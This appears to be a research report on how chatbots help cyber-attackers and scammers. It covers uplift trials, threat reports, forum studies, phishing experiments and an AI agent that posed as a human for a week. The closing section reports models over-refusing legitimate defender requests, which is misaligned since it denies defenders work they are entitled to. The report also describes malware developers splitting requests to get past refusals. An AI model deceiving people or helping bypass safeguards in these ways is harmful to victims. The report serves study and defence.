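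The RAND trial's results were already dated when they appeared. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reports that four new leading models came out while a biology trial was running. The same thing happened in cybersecurity. When RAND gave its own challenges to an AI agent using models from early 2026, the agent solved every one. *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that by December OpenAI's latest models had beaten the hardest simulated network the AI Security Institute had built. The RAND trial therefore measured people using the chatbots of 2025, and is a poor guide to what unskilled people can do with AI now.

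### Do novices or experts gain more?

A chatbot might narrow the gap between novices and experts, because it supplies knowledge that experts already have. But it might also widen the gap, because experts ask better questions and notice wrong answers, as the UK's National Cyber Security Centre argued in 2023. Novices gained more than experienced participants in both the Meta and the RAND studies, which favours the first view. Aguirre and colleagues suggest that their result may be an example of "skill-levelling", which researchers have seen elsewhere. However, technical participants may just have had less room to improve on an easy task.

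The best evidence about how novices go wrong comes from a 24-hour hacking contest at an American university. Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026) gave 41 participants a chat assistant that used Anthropic's Claude models and analysed 2,299 messages in *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*. All the participants had the assistant, so the study could not measure uplift, but it showed how they used the help.

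Most participants had expected to work with the assistant by trial and error, but the most common approach was to paste in the whole challenge with an instruction such as "solve this". People typically ran the suggested command and returned the output within 23 seconds, and they rejected fewer than 1% of suggestions after reviewing them. The person who wrote the challenges examined some of the conversations and thought that these users were acting as an interface between the AI and the computer. Some of the weakest teams pasted in the same challenge repeatedly, hoping for a better answer. This worked 13% of the time, about half the overall success rate of novice users.

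Experts told the assistant what they had noticed and what they suspected, and included the relevant error messages. When novices left this out, the assistant could start on a wrong approach, and the novices would follow it for many messages without realising it was wrong. Laban and Hayashi found much the same problem in their simulated conversations.

Experience with AI also seemed to help. Of the participants who knew little about hacking contests but had a lot of experience with AI, 64% achieved intermediate or high scores. Of those with neither kind of experience, 85% solved one challenge or none. Tang and colleagues conclude that skill with AI can partly make up for a lack of security knowledge. However, they measured AI experience by the number of security challenges that people said they had already solved with AI. Someone who has solved ten of those is not really a beginner at security,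 so the comparison doesn't clearly separate AI skill from security knowledge.

A more convincing case is a participant who reported no experience in any of the contest's subjects. This person repeatedly asked the assistant for explanations and used what they learned in the next request. They solved several challenges and finished second among those with no experience, though they said afterwards that their greatest limitation was not knowing what to ask. Europol had expected people to learn this way, through follow-up questions, but most novices in the contest did not use the assistant like this. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) also gives an encouraging account of a beginner learning with AI, but it covers only one person, who used an agent.

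Tang and colleagues also ran the same Claude models as agents, with no human directing them. The best combination of model and software would have come second in the contest, for less than $100. The agents had up to three attempts at each challenge, though, and those using the weakest model did badly. This comparison still comes closer than the Meta or RAND studies to separating the effect of the interface from that of the model, because the models and challenges were the same. The models could solve challenges that people failed to solve with their help, which suggests that much of the novices' difficulty came from having to describe the problem, judge the answers and pass the results back. The chat interface that made the model accessible to unskilled attackers could therefore also limit how much it helped them.

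Data from Hack The Box, a company that runs hacking exercises and sells security training, suggest that experts gain more from AI than novices do. IT Brief's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) describes a three-day contest in which 120 teams used AI agents and 958 did not. Experienced teams became considerably more productive with AI, while less-skilled teams had weaker results. But the contest was not a randomised trial, and teams that brought agents may have differed from the others in ways that affected their scores. Hack The Box also has a commercial interest in saying that AI's benefits are "not automatic" and depend on the people using it. The results are only indirect evidence about chatbots, because these teams used agents.

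Novices seem to do better when a task consists of a single judgement. *Bridging Expertise Gaps* (Tariq, Singh and colleagues, 2025), a controlled study of 58 people, found that AI help reduced false alarms in phishing detection and missed attacks in intrusion detection. Participants also did better when they later worked alone, which suggests that they had learned something. In these defensive tasks, users had the relevant material in front of them and needed help interpreting it. An attack, however, requires a long series of correct decisions, and a novice who accepts one wrong answer may spend the rest of the day pursuing it.

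The two views are therefore compatible. A chatbot can narrow the gap between beginners and experts on short or introductory tasks, where beginners mostly lack knowledge that it can explain. On long and unfamiliar tasks, experts are likely to gain more because they can steer it. RAND's results fit this pattern only loosely, since even the technical participants hardly ever succeeded on the harder chains.

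In *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026), 16 practitioners who run uplift trials, including some who work on cybersecurity, discuss the method's difficulties, including changing models and participants with very different levels of AI skill. A novice in 2026 may have used chatbots every day for three years, and would probably get more out of the same model than a novice in 2023. The comparison group is changing too, since its members may have learned some of what they know from AI.

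These volunteers also differ from real criminals. A criminal may have weeks instead of eight hours, can ask an accomplice, and can look for an easier victim. But a capture-the-flag challenge always has a solution, and usually nobody is trying to stop the participant from finding it. *STREAM (ChemBio)* warns that incentives may dramatically affect performance, and a volunteer who gives up after an hour loses very little.

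Chatbots may affect crime most by increasing the number of attackers, which uplift trials are not designed to detect. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks* distinguishes four things that AI could change: the number of attackers, how often they attack, how likely they are to succeed, and how much harm they do. Trials such as RAND's mainly measure how likely attackers are to succeed. They recruit people and ask them to attempt an attack, so they cannot count those who would never have tried without a chatbot. If RAND is right that AI motivates novices to continue past the first steps, it may also motivate more people to begin. Victims could then face more attacks even if each attacker were no more likely to succeed.

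## What have attackers used chatbots for?

Attackers have used chatbots mainly to look things up, translate and polish messages, fix code and write reports, much as office workers and programmers do. The evidence comes from threat reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic publish about people whose accounts they have closed, and from academic researchers who read criminal forums. Unlike the volunteers in uplift trials, many of these users meant to do harm, but nobody can check what they would have managed without AI.

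### Research on targets and techniques

The first public cases came in February 2024, when Microsoft and OpenAI announced that they had disrupted operations by five state-backed groups. The groups had used ChatGPT for parts of their attacks, including research on targets and social engineering, according to Paganini's *Nation-state actors are using AI services and LLMs for cyberattacks* (2024). TechRadar reports that Forest Blizzard, a group with links to Russian military intelligence, asked detailed questions about how satellites operate and communicate. Emerald Sleet, a North Korean group, asked how to exploit publicly known software flaws.

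Two years later, attackers still most often used language models for research and for help with problems in their work. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) reports that this use "mirrors that of standard users". To help choose whom to deceive, some attackers asked for organization charts of the finance, security or personnel departments of large companies. One tried to identify the exact make and model of a target's computer and asked for photographs of the person using it.

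Attackers could have found much of this material with a search engine, so the chatbot mainly saved them the work of reading and summarising it, as Europol had expected in 2023. Google's analysts wrote that such research would previously have required significant manual effort, but this was their judgement, not a timed comparison. Code completion would have helped very little with this research. A phishing email that names the wrong head of finance is worse than one that names nobody, so the saving also depends on the chatbot's answers being right.

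### Translation and writing

OpenAI's October 2025 report, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, describes three hacking cases. In one, OpenAI banned a cluster of Chinese-language accounts whose activity overlapped with that of a group already known to the security companies Proofpoint and Volexity. The group's targets included Taiwan's semiconductor industry, American universities and think tanks, and critics of the Chinese Communist Party. OpenAI thought this was consistent with work for Chinese intelligence.

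The users asked for phishing emails in Chinese, English and Japanese. They typically began with a short, polite, formal message from an invented academic or conference organiser. Then they asked ChatGPT to adjust the tone, use a particular region's terms or mention a particular institution. They were not very careful and left implausible contact details in the signatures.

Machine translation is a fairer comparison here than a search engine. A translation program can turn a Chinese draft into readable Japanese, but most can't make the result sound more like a letter from a professor. A chatbot can adjust the tone this way even for a user who cannot judge the Japanese. Dialogue contributes to this ability, but the model must also write well in several languages, and GPT-3 with a good prompt might have managed part of the task.

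The same users wanted help with scripts and malware. OpenAI considered them technically competent but unsophisticated, because they discussed detailed points of encrypting their traffic and then used a simple, unchanging key. They also looked into automating mass phishing with DeepSeek, a Chinese company's model, but OpenAI could not tell whether they did so. In its summary of the hacking cases, OpenAI wrote that its models "consistently refused outright malicious requests". It concluded that the users had mainly gained a little efficiency in work they were already doing.

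Volexity had observed the group's attacks on its victims. Infosecurity Magazine's *China-Aligned UTA0388 Uses AI Tools in Global Phishing Campaigns* reports that Volexity's researchers tracked the group's malware through five versions and presented strong evidence that the group used language models. OpenAI noticed that some code its users were working on resembled that malware. OpenAI relied on Volexity's work to identify the group, so the two accounts are not fully independent, but together they link chatbot requests to attacks on real people. They don't show that the AI-assisted emails fooled more people than the group's earlier ones.

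### Writing and debugging code

In another of the October cases, OpenAI believed that a Russian speaker was using several ChatGPT accounts to develop malware, including a program for controlling other people's computers and tools for stealing passwords. It connected the accounts with criminal groups because the users had posted evidence of their activities in a Telegram channel for those groups.

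ChatGPT refused the developer's direct requests for malicious code, including a keylogger, which records what a victim types. The developer therefore asked for components that also have legitimate uses, and OpenAI thought the developer assembled them elsewhere. Some requests required deep knowledge of Windows, while others were for routine tasks such as generating passwords in bulk. OpenAI found no evidence that its models had given the developer abilities unavailable from public sources.

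Someone who works this way must know which parts a malicious program needs and how to join them, so the method suits a person who could probably have written much of the program anyway. Codex could already write such parts in 2021. Dialogue made them easier to repair, and the developer repeatedly returned to the same code across conversations. But the models of 2025 were also far better at programming than Codex, and we can't tell from this case how much each advantage helped.

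In the third case, the users of a cluster of Korean-language accounts seemed to divide the work among themselves. They used each account for one job, such as adapting browser extensions for Apple computers or setting up private networks, and many of the accounts were active during the same short periods. The users also explored ways to extract saved passwords from browsers and drafted phishing emails about cryptocurrency, disguised as messages from government bodies or financial firms.

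The accounts' activity overlapped with a campaign against South Korean diplomatic missions described by the security company Trellix. OpenAI considered the activity consistent with North Korean hackers but did not attribute the accounts to them. OpenAI mentions no refusals in this case, perhaps because so many of the requests could have come from an ordinary developer. It found no sign that ChatGPT had written the malware used in that campaign, and again no evidence of abilities beyond what was publicly available.

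*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) gives a better idea than these three cases of how common each use is. It analyses 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026, and sorts the users' activity with MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques. About 67% had used Anthropic's Claude models to develop malware and 65% to disguise files or code, but only 6.5% had used them to move from one computer to another inside a victim's network. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre had worried in 2023 about intruders who ask a chatbot what to do next, but most people in this sample wanted help before they broke in.

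About 80% of the accounts in the analysis had used Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programming. Guru and colleagues gave every account a risk score and found no statistically detectable difference in scores between people who used only the chat window, only the API or only agentic tools.

That is weak evidence that the interface makes no difference. At most about 166 accounts had never used Claude Code, so the analysis could easily have missed a moderate difference. All 832 users had looked harmful enough to ban, so the sample excludes people who asked a chatbot for a little help and gave up. The score also gives more points for using the API and agentic tools, so if the totals really were equal, the chat users must have scored higher on something else, such as intended harm.

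### Running the operation's paperwork

OpenAI's June 2025 report, also called *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), describes people who seemed to be applying for remote IT jobs under false identities. Their behaviour matched schemes that investigators have publicly linked to North Korea, though OpenAI could not determine their location or nationality.

The organisers used ChatGPT to write CVs for particular job advertisements, to write what looked like advertisements for recruiting helpers, and to find out how to operate an employer's laptop from another country. The helpers used it to fill in applications and to write to the organisers about their pay. Some users also had it answer coding tests and interview questions. OpenAI mentions no refusals and could not say how many applications succeeded.

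Only part of this work needed a conversation. The organisers produced many of the CVs with scripts that called the model repeatedly, much as a program might have used GPT-3. Dialogue was more useful for answering an interviewer's unexpected question within seconds, when a search engine would have been too slow.

Other users had chatbots do routine office work. The June report describes a Chinese influence operation (a covert attempt to sway public opinion) whose members used ChatGPT to write what appeared to be a performance review of their own campaign. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), from February, describes a romance-scam network that used ChatGPT to translate messages between Chinese-speaking supervisors and Indonesian-speaking workers and to write daily reports on victims. A chatbot can turn a supervisor's rough notes into a report in another language without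 anyone setting up special software. Search engines and code-completion models are little help with this kind of work.

The paperwork attackers bring to a chatbot can reveal more about their operations than the code they ask for. A user with links to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister, and it refused. The user later asked it to edit status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT. OpenAI also noted that the job applicants had exposed themselves more by using AI at every step, because its investigators could see each stage of the scheme.

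### Did attackers gain anything new?

OpenAI reported in October 2025 that attackers were generally "building AI into their existing workflows, rather than building new workflows around AI". The company based this finding on more than 40 networks it had disrupted since February 2024, including influence operations and scams as well as hacking.

Sandra Joyce, a vice-president at Google Threat Intelligence, had similarly written that until January 2025 attackers used Gemini, Google's chatbot, mostly to be more productive. The November 2025 edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* reported a new phase, in which attackers were deploying malware that uses AI while it runs. The February 2026 edition again described productivity gains in researching targets, social engineering and malware development.

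In May 2026, Google reported the first zero-day exploit that it believed a criminal had developed with AI. A zero-day exploit uses a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about. This one let an attacker who already had a valid password skip the second login step of a popular administration tool. Google's analysts inferred the use of AI from the style of the code, which included tutorial-like comments and an invented severity rating. They did not think the model was Gemini, and they may have stopped the attack before it began.

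Anthropic's account of how attackers use chatbots changed faster. In most of the hacking operations described in its September 2026 report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, AI agents carried out or coordinated parts of the attack. The Next Web still introduced these cases under the heading "Cheaper attacks, not new ones" in its article *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*.

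The companies' conclusions can all be true, since one new exploit changes what is possible without changing what most attackers do. But OpenAI's standard is whether a model gives someone an ability they could not have obtained elsewhere. This is a poor measure of harm, because a group that writes its emails in half the time can approach twice as many people without gaining a new ability.

### What threat reports leave out

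OpenAI's finding also depends on what its investigators could see. They had the users' requests but generally could not tell what people did with the answers, and they could not follow anyone who switched to another company's model or to an open-weight one. The Chinese-language group was studying DeepSeek, and the campaign against the Japanese prime minister apparently went ahead without ChatGPT.

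Careless attackers are easier to catch. The Russian-speaking developer's accounts could be traced to Telegram posts, and someone in the Chinese-language group had registered with an email address that had reportedly sent phishing messages. One scam worker in Cambodia asked ChatGPT for tax advice and gave "scammer" as their occupation. More cautious attackers can look like legitimate customers, and OpenAI acknowledges that a meaningful share of the activity it investigates falls into this "gray zone".

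Providers then choose what to publish. Anthropic wrote in September that its cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel ones. Guru and colleagues included only accounts with enough detail to classify, which probably favours heavy users. OpenAI's reports of February and June 2026 describe scams and influence operations but no malware development, though malware developers may still have been using ChatGPT.

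The companies also have an interest in how misuse of their models is portrayed. A provider looks responsible when its models refuse and its investigators catch criminals, and it may also benefit from a reputation for powerful models. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) described accounts, probably Chinese, that blamed data centres for rising electricity bills. OpenAI depends on data centres, so it had a stake in the debate it was reporting on, but it did say that most of the posts had attracted little or no attention.

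### What criminals write on their forums

Academic studies of underground forums offer an outside check on security companies' claims. In *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) argue that these companies have clear incentives to present small experiments as a major phenomenon. The researchers instead studied a Cambridge Cybercrime Centre archive of more than 100 million posts from underground forums and chat channels. They used a keyword search to find 97,895 discussions of AI that had started between November 2022 and December 2025, and analysed 3,203 of them closely.

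A language model picked out 2,603 of those discussions as relevant to programming with AI, and the researchers drew the other 600 at random from across the forums and topics. The model's selection made AI-assisted programming look far more common than it was. In the random samples, people more often used AI for other things, such as filling websites with text.

Hughes and colleagues found that chatbots had mostly replaced searching for error messages and copying from programmers' reference sites. People who could already program saved time, often in their legitimate jobs. Beginners got little from AI, and ready-made scripts served them better. The researchers found no credible account of anyone using a language model to find a new vulnerability. AI had made more difference to businesses that were already highly automated, such as social media bots, romance fraud and websites built to attract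 advertising money.

They also doubted that chatbots were training many new hackers. Forum members were very interested in "Dark AI", models such as WormGPT that sellers advertised as unrestricted, but hardly any described learning or building something useful with one. The apparent developers of one such product eventually wrote that it was just ChatGPT without the restrictions. Newcomers seemed to value the company of other hackers as much as the knowledge.

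The researchers later extended the search to July 2026, bringing the total to 175,290 discussions, and analysed a further 575. From January 2026, many forum members began using Claude for programming, as legitimate developers were doing. Beginners still complained that they could not get anything useful out of it without expertise. Hughes and colleagues also cite a smaller study by Benoît Dupont and two co-authors, who analysed 160 discussions and likewise found little successful use of AI products made for criminals.

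Like the forum searches of 2023, the study misses criminals who keep quiet, and those behind Google's zero-day exploit may well be among them. Hughes and colleagues reply that if AI had brought large gains, forum members would by now be selling tools and guides based on it. This argument is reasonable, but people may also stop discussing a method once it works, which is how the researchers themselves interpret a decline in discussions of AI-written articles. Unlike the discussions of malware, though, those began with a burst of success stories.

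Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues (2026), in *All the Pieces Matter!*, counted how often fraudsters mentioned AI in 67,976 posts and 305,048 comments from nine communities on Dread, a large forum on the anonymity network Tor. The data covers February 2018 to January 2026. Monthly mentions rose about twentyfold after ChatGPT's release. Some of that may reflect changes in the forum's overall activity, since the figure is a count, not a share of all messages.

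Even with this increase, AI terms appeared in only 0.30% of all posts and comments. The hacking community accounted for 62% of the mentions, and AI terms appeared in 1.04% of its posts and comments. The researchers describe AI as "saturating" the communities where people exchange knowledge, but that word is too strong for a share of about 1%. They found a total of eight mentions in the communities devoted to defrauding banks and laundering the proceeds.

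Those eight mentions probably understate how much fraudsters use AI. Someone trying a new program to break into computers may well ask a forum for advice, but a fraudster who has ChatGPT translate a message to a victim has little reason to post about it.

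## Can a chatbot deceive people in conversation?

A fraudster can deceive someone with one well-written message or by keeping up an exchange for hours or weeks. A single message requires only good text, and a base model such as GPT-3 could already write some. In an exchange, the fraudster has to answer what the victim says and remember it the next day, which is closer to what developers train chatbots to do. In experiments, AI has done both well enough to fool a good share of participants. There is much less evidence that real victims have lost more money as a result.

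### Single messages

In *Devising and Detecting Phishing*, Heiding, Schneier and colleagues (2023) emailed 112 people at an American university an offer related to Starbucks and recorded who clicked the link. The first group received an existing scam email, the second an email written by GPT-4, and the third an email the researchers wrote using the V-Triad, a set of rules for making deceptive messages credible and relevant. The fourth group received a GPT-4 email that the researchers had improved using those rules.

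Between 19% and 28% of recipients clicked on the existing scam email, 30–44% on the GPT-4 email, 69–79% on the researchers' own and 43–81% on the combined version. The lower figure in each range includes everyone, while the higher one excludes people who showed no sign of reading the email. GPT-4 alone did much worse than a skilled person, but each group received only one email, so the study compared four emails, not four ways of writing them. For example, the researchers' email named the university and the GPT-4 email did not.

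*Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) tested spear phishing, which tailors a message to its target. The researchers' software searched the web for information about each target, compiled a profile and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write an email based on it. The 101 participants were split into four groups. Of those sent the AI emails, 54% clicked, the same rate as for an email written by human experts, compared with 12% for an ordinary scam email. When a person checked and corrected the AI's work, the rate was 56%.

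The comparison with experts is loose because the experts wrote one email for their whole group, advertising research projects open to any discipline, while the AI wrote a separate email for each person. With about 25 people per group, chance alone could also create or hide a difference of nearly 30 percentage points. In both studies, participants had signed up to receive "targeted marketing emails", which probably made them more likely to click.

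*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) was a much larger test, on about 7,700 employees of a German university. The researchers ran small open-weight models on their own hardware, and the staff knew that a phishing exercise was coming. Of the 3,310 people sent a personalised AI email, 10.0% clicked, compared with 3.7% for a generic AI email and 4.1% for a generic email written by a person.

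The researchers describe this as almost tripling the click rate, but the personalised emails went only to people with public information online, while most of the generic emails went to people without any. Among people with such information, roughly 6% clicked on the generic emails, so personalisation less than doubled the rate. The people with the longest profiles clicked least, apparently because the models wrote vaguer emails when given richer profiles.

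A senior researcher also wrote 100 personalised emails by hand, using the same information and spending seven minutes on each. Of the recipients, 24.2% clicked, so a skilled person was still far more persuasive than these models. But the models needed only about 45 seconds and three cents per email. At these rates, the researcher would get about two clicks per hour of work, while a single graphics processor would get about eight per hour with almost no human labour.

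Other trials inside organisations also found AI emails effective. *Large Language Model Lateral Spear Phishing* (2024) describes an 11-month test on roughly 9,000 employees of a large public university. The test used lateral phishing, in which the message seems to come from inside the organisation. According to Czybik and colleagues, the AI emails in this test could match those written by people. They also cite a trial by Weinz and colleagues at several organisations, where click rates exceeded 30%, particularly in smaller companies.

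The chat window contributed little to the 2024 and 2026 results, because a program called the models at least once for every recipient, without anyone discussing each email with a chatbot. The models still needed to follow instructions, and the attacker needed software to collect the information and send the emails. A chat window helps a fraudster who cannot program to write a few good messages, but producing thousands of personalised ones requires automation.

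### Where the fiftyfold profit comes from

The 2024 study also estimated that AI could make phishing up to 50 times more profitable. In its economic model, the expected profit from one email is

m × p × q − w × t − C

where m is the money gained from a successful attack, p the chance that the recipient clicks, and q the chance that a click leads to a payment. The attacker's costs are the time spent on the email (t), valued at the hourly wage they could earn elsewhere (w), and a fixed cost (C) for sending the email and running the AI.

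Heiding and colleagues took p from their experiment and set m at $136, an industry estimate. They found no credible figure for q, so they used the lowest, median and highest rates at which clicks turn into sales in legitimate marketing (0.6%, 2.35% and 7.9%). They assumed that an AI email takes one minute of the attacker's time and an expert's email takes 30 minutes.

An AI user's hourly profit is about 50 times an expert's only in the case most favourable to attackers, with the highest conversion rate and a Russian wage of $5.47 an hour. In that case, an AI email brings in $5.78 (136 × 0.538 × 0.079) and leaves about $5.64 after costs. An expert's email leaves about $3.08, so the AI user's profit per email is less than twice the expert's. But the AI user sends 60 emails an hour and the expert sends two, so their hourly profits are about $339 and $6, a ratio of roughly 55. In every other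 case the expert loses money, so the ratio is not meaningful.

The estimate therefore depends mainly on the doubtful assumption that an expert needs 30 minutes per email. In the experiment, the experts' one email went to about 25 people, so half an hour of work would come to little more than a minute per person. Heiding and colleagues reasonably argue that one email would not suit a larger and more varied audience, but they never measured the click rate of the individually written emails whose cost they assumed. If an expert needed only seven minutes per email, as the researcher in Germany did, the ratio would fall from 55 to about 8.

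*Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026), the journal version of the study, replaces the Russian wage with a global average of $2.25. The ratio is then about 36, though the summary still gives 50. In both versions, the researchers acknowledge that the profits are probably too high because the model leaves out the time needed to turn a click into money. Developing the software would also cost an estimated $16,120. In the 2024 version, an attacker would have to email 2,859 people to recover that sum at the highest conversion rate and 54,123 at the lowest.

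Heiding and colleagues also tested AI as a defence. Claude 3.5 Sonnet detected 97.25% of 363 phishing emails and raised no false alarms. It missed about ten emails, all ordinary scams from public databases, and caught only 81% of such scams. AI had written more than four-fifths of the phishing emails, so the overall score is weak evidence of how Claude would do with a typical inbox. The test also included only 18 legitimate emails, so the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 15%, which would make a mail filter unusable.

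### A week of conversation

Among studies of longer exchanges, the experiment closest to a real scam concerns romance-baiting, in which a fraudster befriends or courts someone online for weeks and then persuades them to put money into a fake investment. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) asked volunteers to chat with two partners on WhatsApp for seven days, for at least 15 minutes a day with each. The volunteers thought both partners were people, but one was an AI agent running mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Both partners followed a trust-building plan that the researchers had based on scammers' playbooks, without any romantic content.

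Afterwards, the 22 people who finished the study rated each partner on three established questionnaires about trust and connection. The AI scored significantly higher overall and on emotional trust. It also scored higher on reliability and on a scale for trust in online communication, but those differences were not statistically significant. Participants sent 70–80% of their messages to the AI. Several described it as an unusually attentive listener, and one called its company "almost addictive".

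To measure compliance, each partner asked the participant on the last day to install a harmless app. Ten people (46%) agreed to the AI's request and four (18%) to the human's. Since everyone received both requests, the strength of this result depends on how many people agreed to only one. If even one person agreed to the human's request but not the AI's, the difference would not meet the usual threshold for statistical significance. The human also recommended a puzzle game and the AI a productivity tool, so some people may have preferred the AI's app.

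The human partners were university recruits with six hours of training, who chatted as part of their regular work. Gressel and colleagues acknowledge that real scammers have months of practice and that those forced into the work are desperate to succeed. The study therefore shows that AI can win people's trust over a week, but not that it does so better than a professional scammer. Real victims can also stop replying at any time, and installing a free app is a much smaller step than handing over savings.

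Some participants briefly suspected the AI, usually because it knew so much, but nearly all of them accepted its excuses. When the researchers revealed that one partner was an AI, 20 of the 22 participants correctly identified which. The researchers attributed this to hindsight. It may also mean that people notice the signs but have no reason to act on them until someone suggests that their friend might be a machine. If so, a warning might help.

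This kind of deception requires a model that can hold a conversation, but it does not require a chat window. Gressel and colleagues found that an ordinary chatbot would have been recognizable as one because it answers instantly and never starts a conversation, so they built software around the model to handle timing and keep track of earlier days. Once such a system is running, the attacker does not have to write anything to the victim. A base model would probably have been much harder to keep in character for a week.

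### How scam operations divide the work

Gressel and colleagues also interviewed 145 people who had worked in the scam business, mostly in compounds in Southeast Asia. Most were low-level workers, many of them trafficked. In a division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff found victims and built their trust. They had to hand the victims over to senior staff, who took their money.

All 34 people interviewed from late 2024 onwards described using ChatGPT every day. Scam workers pasted in a draft or a victim's messages, asked for a translation, a better tone or a suggested reply, and copied the result back. The chat window matters here because a worker with a few weeks' training can use it without special software. Some groups were testing automated greetings, and others had workers use AI to answer several victims at once. Nobody reported a scam that AI ran from beginning to end.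 Insiders said the main obstacle to full automation was cost, because trafficked labour was still cheaper than paying for a model through an API.

The romance-scam network in OpenAI's February 2026 report had automated more of the work. It posed as a dating agency for young men in Indonesia and probably operated from Cambodia. The scammers used ChatGPT to write social media advertisements for a high-end dating and escort service, which they aimed at men interested in golf, yachts and fine dining. The advertisements led to an AI chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist. It asked each man what kind of woman and relationship he wanted, then sent him to the messaging app Telegram.

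On Telegram, the men chatted with both automated software and human workers who used ChatGPT. The scammers steered them to fake dating platforms, where a "mentor" pressed them to complete a series of tasks, each requiring a larger payment. The mentor used ChatGPT to write and translate these messages. Finally, the scammers invented fees to get one last large sum, then blocked each victim once he had paid as much as he could.

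OpenAI thought the network was probably defrauding hundreds of people a month. The scammers' messages suggested an income of thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI could not verify this. OpenAI identified the targeted advertisements as a key reason people engaged with the scam. The chatbot could only talk to men who had clicked on an advertisement, so the scam depended on buying advertisements, which does not require AI, as well as on the chatbot's persuasiveness.

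Fraud is also hard to detect when the conversation is friendly. Gressel and colleagues ran three companies' content filters on 250 simulated conversations from the early stages of romance-baiting scams. The filters flagged some of the conversations, but every alert was a false alarm triggered by a harmless remark. In contrast, one of the filters caught almost all of a set of simulated tax scams, in which the messages contained open threats.

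### Language as a lost protection

Fraudsters writing in a foreign language used to need a translator or risk obvious mistakes. In Trend Micro's *Proliferation of AI driven Attacks Anticipated in 2024* (2023), Eric Skinner, a vice-president at the company, warned that models "proficient in any language" would remove the odd formatting and grammatical errors that reveal phishing. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre had made a similar forecast in March 2023.

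The Record's *Japan orgs targeted by CoGUI phishing kit impersonating Amazon, Rakuten* quotes Ryan Kalember, chief strategy officer at the security company Proofpoint, as saying that the language barrier Trend Micro had described in Japan was gone. He thinks chatbots help with both the language and the cultural conventions of a Japanese business letter. Proofpoint's figures seem to support this. The Sun Malaysia's *Over 80% of global scam emails targeted Japan in May* (2025) reports that 81.4% of the 240 million scam emails Proofpoint analysed that month targeted Japanese speakers. Worldwide, the monthly total of scam emails was between 100 and 200 million before 2025, then rose above 500 million.

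AI can explain only part of this. According to The Sun Malaysia, the surge began around February 2022, nine months before ChatGPT's launch, and most of the scams aimed at Japan used a Chinese-language cybercrime tool. Many of the emails impersonated securities firms. A gang can send the same email of this kind to millions of people, so it needs only one good translation and could have hired someone to write it.

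Language is a greater obstacle in a long exchange, because the scammer has to understand and answer every reply. The insiders Gressel and colleagues interviewed described using ChatGPT to write to victims in Arabic, Cantonese, Spanish, Portuguese, French and Italian. OpenAI also describes fake law firms that offered to recover money people had already lost to fraud. These scammers most often used ChatGPT to translate messages to and from victims, and they sometimes asked for American English or the style of a lawyer.

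### From clicks to losses

None of these experiments measured financial losses. A click can infect a computer or lead to a fake login page, but many people who click go no further. Heiding and colleagues had to use conversion rates from marketing because nobody had measured how many people continue after clicking. When a reader of *Human study on AI spear phishing campaigns*, an online summary of the 2024 study, asked why scammers had not yet fully exploited such an effective method, the researchers replied that it was "just a matter of time".

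Trends in reported crime do not establish whether chatbots can deceive people. Heiding and colleagues note that phishing reports to the FBI rose from about 115,000 in 2019 to 300,000 in 2023, but ChatGPT was available for only the last 13 months of that period. Romance-baiting was already a large business before scammers had chatbots. Gressel and colleagues cite an estimate that criminals laundered more than $75 billion in stolen cryptocurrency over four years through accounts linked to scams, but they do not say how much of it involved AI.

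Chen, Wu and colleagues give a more direct figure in *SoK*, a survey of research on AI-written phishing. They cite the FBI's 2025 report for losses of over $10.3 million from phishing that involved language models. They also cite Microsoft's claim that AI-enabled phishing operations achieve click rates of up to 54%, compared with about 12% for traditional campaigns. Heiding and colleagues obtained the same percentages in a 2024 experiment with 101 volunteers, so Microsoft's figures may well come from that experiment and not from real attacks.

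The $10.3 million is very small compared with the sums involved in romance-baiting, but it probably leaves out many cases. Victims can report the use of AI only if they notice it, and most of the people who chatted with Gressel's agent for a week weren't sure it was an AI until the researchers told them.

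## How far do refusals, monitoring and account bans limit misuse?

A chatbot's provider can restrict how people use it. ChatGPT launched with trained refusals and a content filter, and providers have since added more safeguards around their models. These measures probably stop a good deal of casual misuse and slow down some of the rest. They also hinder defenders, and attackers can avoid them by using a model that no provider controls.

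### One question, two kinds of user

A model can base a refusal only on the conversation. It cannot check who is typing or whether they have permission to work on the system they describe. For example, an administrator might ask how to list every device on an office network to find machines that are missing updates, while an intruder might ask the same question to choose the next machine to attack. Both need the same answer, so a refusal hinders the administrator as much as the intruder. Security specialists call such knowledge dual-use. Most chatbots would answer such a basic question, but the same problem arises with requests to analyse malware or test whether a flaw is exploitable, where a wrong guess about the user does more harm.

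In *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026), Campbell, Kale and colleagues at the company Scale AI measured how often models refuse to help defenders. They analysed 2,390 legitimate requests from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams protect working systems against professional attackers. The models refused 12.2% of these requests, counting vague answers that avoided useful detail as refusals. The rate was 43.8% for hardening, which means changing a system to make it more secure, 34.3% for malware analysis, and zero for reading logs.

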